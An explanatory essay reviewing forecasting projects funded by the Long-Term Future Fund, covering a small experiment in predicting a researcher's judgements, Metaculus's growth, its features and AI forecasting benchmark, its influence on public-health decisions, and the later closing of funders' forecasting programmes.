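The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She chose 10 claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution, and spent about three minutes on a first estimate of each. One claim was that Britain's laws had favoured industrialisation more than those of continental Europe. The forecasters predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and earned more if they beat the group's combined forecast. She then spent six hours researching eight randomly chosen claims from the 10.

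The project used two groups of forecasters. The first had 19 people, recruited mainly through effective altruism events and other forecasting platforms. The organisers added the second group after the main experiment, recruiting it through Positly, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports an average score of about −0.5 for the first group's combined forecast and about −4 for the online workers. These are logarithmic scores, based on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and the figures fit a scale on which halving that probability lowers the score by one point. So −0.5 is like giving about 70 per cent to an event that then happens, and −4 is like giving it about 5 or 6 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the forecasts were probability distributions.

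That is a large gap, but Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates also scored about −4. Logarithmic scores penalise overconfidence heavily, so much of the improvement may have come from making her first guesses less certain. The organisers raised this possibility themselves. Most of the gain came from the first two predictions on each question. This could be because averaging two or three people's curves was enough to widen the estimate, because the best forecaster tended to go first, or because later forecasters copied the combined forecast, which Foretold displayed to everybody.

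Asking the 19 forecasters cost an estimated 20 per cent more than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organisers' time. The group provided 72 or 73 per cent as much value per unit of cost as she did, which implies a little under 90 per cent as much information in total. A smaller group might have been much cheaper, because the later predictions added little, but the organisers had not set out to minimise the cost.

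The project team called the work an exploration and warned that the sample was small and that no single result was very robust. The online workers were at a disadvantage because they did not know whose opinion they were predicting. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their probabilities removed, before she reached her own conclusions, so the forecasters could have influenced the answers they were trying to predict. Her judgements changed little when she researched two claims for another three hours each and reread her notes on the others a week later. This suggests she was consistent, but it does not show that her judgements about the industrial revolution were correct.

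The result was mildly good news for the fund. It showed that Foretold could support an unusual experiment, as Gooen had designed it to, and that a small crowd could predict a careful researcher's judgements surprisingly well. But Lagerros had proposed to save AI safety researchers time, and this experiment dealt with economic history, took hours of a researcher's time and cost more than asking her directly. The organisers also suspected that the most important questions might be the hardest to delegate. They hoped to test the method more rigorously and reduce its cost, but so far it is a promising idea that has been tested in only one small trial.

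## What became of Metaculus

Metaculus is the only one of the three projects that grew into a large forecasting platform. In 2019 it had about 10,000 users and 120,000 predictions. In September 2022, Metaculus (2022) announced that it had passed one million predictions on more than 6,000 questions. Predictions had grown about eightfold in three and a half years, and the average number per question had risen from about 120 to about 170.

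The growth continued. According to Metaculus (2025), more than 17,000 people registered in early 2025 for a contest it ran with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, which is more than the site's whole membership in 2019. But the contest offered $25,000 in prizes, and the previous one had led to job offers, which may have attracted many people who didn't stay. Total numbers of users and staff would be a better measure of growth, but the 2025 update doesn't give them.

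Habryka had also worried that Metaculus was competing with the richer Good Judgment Project, but a year later he had changed his mind. He wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report that Metaculus had significant advantages because its users could enter probability distributions and its team chose questions he found much more important. This was his impression as a user, and he was assessing a grant he had recommended himself.

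### A full-time leader

Habryka's main prediction was that Metaculus would struggle without someone working on it full time. By April 2020 he believed Tamay Besiroglu was doing so. He did not say when Besiroglu had started or whether the fund's money had paid the salary, but he had wanted the grant to make this kind of hire possible.

Metaculus later named Gaia Dempsey its full-time chief executive in an undated announcement. She had been with the team for more than a year, first as an adviser and then leading its pandemic project. Aguirre remained president of the board. Dempsey held the post by September 2022, when she signed the announcement about the millionth prediction. Deger Turan took over in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

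Metaculus did well after it found full-time leaders. This is consistent with Habryka's prediction but does not test it, because he predicted what would happen without a full-time leader, and Metaculus lacked one for only about a year after the grant. The pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the rise of AI also gave people more reasons to visit a forecasting site.

### The promised features

Aguirre had asked for money for two expansions. The first was a set of social features, and Metaculus built some of them. In January 2020 it started the Bentham Prize, the sort of incentive for sharing information that Aguirre had proposed, which paid $300, $200 and $100 every two weeks for the most valuable user contributions. Metaculus later added custom notifications. A staff member who posts as christian described them as alerts that users could set for new comments, an approaching deadline or a shift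 in the group forecast. By early 2025 the site also had 40 communities, most of them unlisted, for groups such as university teams and forecasting courses. These are close to the private groups in the application, although Metaculus still called them exploratory. There is no clear sign that Metaculus built private messaging, or the proposed system for following other people's predictions and forming small teams around a question.

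The second expansion, a network of linked questions, was more original and took almost seven years. The first step was the conditional pair, which christian (2023) announced in *Metaculus Introduces New 'Conditional Pair' Forecast Questions for Making Conditional Predictions*. Forecasters estimate the probability of event A if event B happens, and again if B does not. Suppose they give A a 60 per cent chance with B and a 20 per cent chance without it. If B is 30 per cent likely, the overall chance of A is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20, or 32 per cent. If news then raises the chance of B to 80 per cent, the chance of A should rise to 52 per cent. In a network of such links, news about one event would change the forecasts for all the events that depend on it.

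Chevalier, who works at Metaculus, says in *Predictions as Public Works Project* that Metaculus always saw these pairs as a first step. Chevalier wanted to join them into trees, so that a reader could set one event to true or false and see how the other probabilities change.

Metaculus had something close to Aguirre's network by February 2026. Hickman (2026), in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, called question links "a relatively new feature" and described an experiment with them. Users drew links between questions, and Metaculus gave each participant a bot that made daily forecasts using that person's links. When a bot's forecast on one question changed, the bot took that into account when forecasting linked questions. Metaculus compared each bot with an otherwise identical baseline bot without links, so any lasting difference in score should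 come from the links. Hickman expected the results to be noisy.

Aguirre imagined that the crowd would supply the links and a statistical model would pass the information along. In the 2026 version, people still draw the links, but a language model replaces the statistical one. Nobody could have built this version with $70,000 in 2019, so the delay may have helped the idea.

### How much credit the grant deserves

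The fund's second grant, of $65,000, was meant to make Metaculus useful to effective altruist and other organisations. The two grants came to $135,000, only $15,000 less than Aguirre had first requested. Paying in two parts let Habryka see whether Metaculus would find a leader before he recommended the rest. This was sensible given his doubts, and it does not seem to have held the project back much.

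Metaculus later operated on a much larger scale. At one point it was advertising for a chief of staff, a chief technology officer, a head of AI forecasting and two people to run its forecasting programmes. In September 2022 it was looking for three more people for its AI team. At a rough guess of $100,000 a year each, those eight posts would cost more than eleven times the 2019 grant every year. Coefficient Giving also gave Metaculus several million dollars.

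So the $70,000 grant contributed very little to what Metaculus did in 2025 and 2026. Its counterfactual effect was probably greatest in the first year or two. Metaculus had been running since 2016 and would most likely have survived without the grant, but it had no full-time staff, and the money could have let it hire somebody sooner. An earlier hire might have helped it attract larger funders, in which case the grant did more good than its size suggests. That is plausible, but neither Metaculus nor the fund has published the accounts that would show whether it happened.

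### Grant or investment

Some readers thought the fund should not have made a grant. One commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund post described the three forecasting projects as small companies and asked why the fund was not investing in them. If it invested, the fund would own part of each company and could spend its share of any profit on other projects, whereas a grant leaves all the profit with the owners.

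Another commenter replied that Metaculus was the only company among the three projects. This person liked the idea of a fund that could invest, but thought the legal work was probably not worth it for about one suitable company a year. Habryka had raised a similar difficulty about Gooen's project. He thought it would be legally confusing for the fund to own a stake in someone else's organisation, and was not sure the rules for American charities allowed it.

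The reply about cost is persuasive for a sum as small as $70,000, but would be less so for the millions that came later. The better defence of the grant is that Metaculus has since given the public a good deal of what an investor would have kept. In September 2022 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that still has owners but has a public purpose written into its charter. It committed to developing the forecasting community, helping organisations that serve the public make decisions, and giving the public more access to forecasts, and it promised to report on these commitments every year. It appears to have kept this legal form.

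Turan (2024) then announced that Metaculus would make its code open source, letting anyone copy and improve it. By early 2025, a third of code contributors came from outside the company, and a dozen organisations had made their own copies. The fund could not have counted on this in 2019 and had not made it a condition of the grant.

### AI systems as forecasters

In the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus launched the AI Forecasting Benchmark, a series of quarterly contests that compare bots with its best human forecasters. The contest for the first quarter of 2025 had $30,000 in prizes and a wider range of question types. In the second quarter, 54 bot-makers competed on 348 questions, and the professional forecasters still beat the bots by a statistically significant margin, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*. AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so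 that result is a poor guide to who would win now.

Good forecasters' limited time held back all three projects, and bots could solve that problem. They could keep up the thousands of forecasts that Lagerros and Goldhaber thought research on AI might need, which volunteers could never do. Chevalier suggested using language models to give sensible starting forecasts on questions that few people had answered, and to turn forecasters' written arguments into quantitative models. Chevalier thought Gooen's language, Squiggle, was the obvious choice for the quantitative models.

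Metaculus has also tried a new approach to operationalisation, which is to combine many precise questions into an index. A question such as "Will we be ready for AGI in 2030?" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) is too vague to score, but any precise version leaves out most of what matters. Each question in the index has a weight, and a sign that determines whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the total. Readers can see exactly how Metaculus calculated the total, but the choice of questions and weights is still a matter of opinion.

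### Whether the forecasts changed decisions

In his application to the Long-Term Future Fund, Aguirre named better decisions as the medium-term goal of the whole project. The best evidence that Metaculus has achieved this comes from public health. During the pandemic it ran a tournament for the Virginia Department of Health, which used the forecasts in its planning sessions and shared them with epidemiologists, local health staff and the governor's office. In a message posted by the user christian, Justin Crow, who coordinated the department's forecasting work, told the forecasters that they had made Virginia better able to handle the Delta and Omicron waves. The forecasts therefore reached people with decisions to make, but Crow was congratulating the winners and did not name any decision that the forecasts had changed.

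The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) included group forecasts in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. According to Metaculus, it had never done this before. Eight of the site's professional forecasters also gave the agency detailed analysis.

In the 2023–24 flu season, Metaculus users predicted when hospital admissions would peak in ten US states and how high the peak would be. Thomas McAndrew of Lehigh University used their predictions to train a model that made forecasts for all 50 states. He found that group forecasts tended to be more accurate when they gave more weight to people with good records, though both the weighted and unweighted versions underestimated the peak early in the season. This is a modest use, but it is easier to check than a testimonial because researchers can compare the model's forecasts with what happened.

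Bridgewater used its contest to find people to hire, which is a real decision but not one that a fund for the long-term future would have had in mind.

The evidence is weaker for AI, the area that mattered most to the fund. Metaculus ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, as christian announced. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has cited Metaculus forecasts. These are signs that people who work on AI risk pay attention to the site, but not evidence that it changed what any government or AI company did.

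This fits Vaniver's complaint about how rarely organisations adopt prediction markets, and Metaculus's staff partly agree. Chevalier wrote that forecasting should lead to better decisions but "no one knows the best way to do it". Newcomers do not know what to do with a forecast of 75 per cent, and they may have to read 30 comments to find out where it came from. Many questions are also badly chosen, because no answer to them would change anyone's mind.

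Chevalier responded by proposing experiments. In one, forecasters and decision-makers would write questions together. In another, forecasters would predict the consequences of a choice before anyone made it, for example Britain's national income in 2030 if it voted to leave the European Union and if it voted to stay.

Such pairs are easy to misread. Forecasters might expect higher unemployment if a government passes a stimulus package than if it does not, only because they think governments pass such packages when the economy is already weak. A minister who took the forecast as advice would wrongly reject the package. Chevalier saw this problem and suggested asking forecasters directly how much difference a policy would make. But nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so Metaculus could not score the answers and would have to trust forecasters based on their record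 on other questions.

As the defenders say, poor questions and unclear presentation put people off, and Metaculus can improve both, but these may not be the main obstacle. Better software would not help an official who understands a forecast but has no freedom to act on it, or one who would rather not have to answer for a public number.

### The funders' forecasting programmes

In June 2026, Gooen advised someone who hoped to raise about $1 million for similar work. He wrote that two large funders, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had taken an interest in the field and that both programmes had "closed fairly quickly". QURI had usually asked for much less than $1 million and had still struggled to raise money.

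The two programmes ended for different reasons. The FTX Future Fund depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and collapsed with it in November 2022, so its closure was not a judgement on forecasting. Coefficient Giving chose to close its Forecasting Fund, which it says has been inactive since 30 March 2026, but it gives no reason. The fund had supported platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to get forecasts used in high-stakes decisions. The change seems to have come quickly, because Coefficient Giving had invited proposals for using AI to improve forecasting in a newsletter from late 2025.

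Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other programmes, such as one on advanced AI, and its staff predict how their grants will turn out so that they can check their judgement later. But forecasting projects no longer have their own budget there, and presumably have to compete with direct work on AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund is closing as well. Its announcement, *Closing the LTFF*, explains that few others were making AI safety grants when the fund began in 2017, whereas several funders now have large programmes. The fund is spending its remaining money, part of which will start a new fund for AI.
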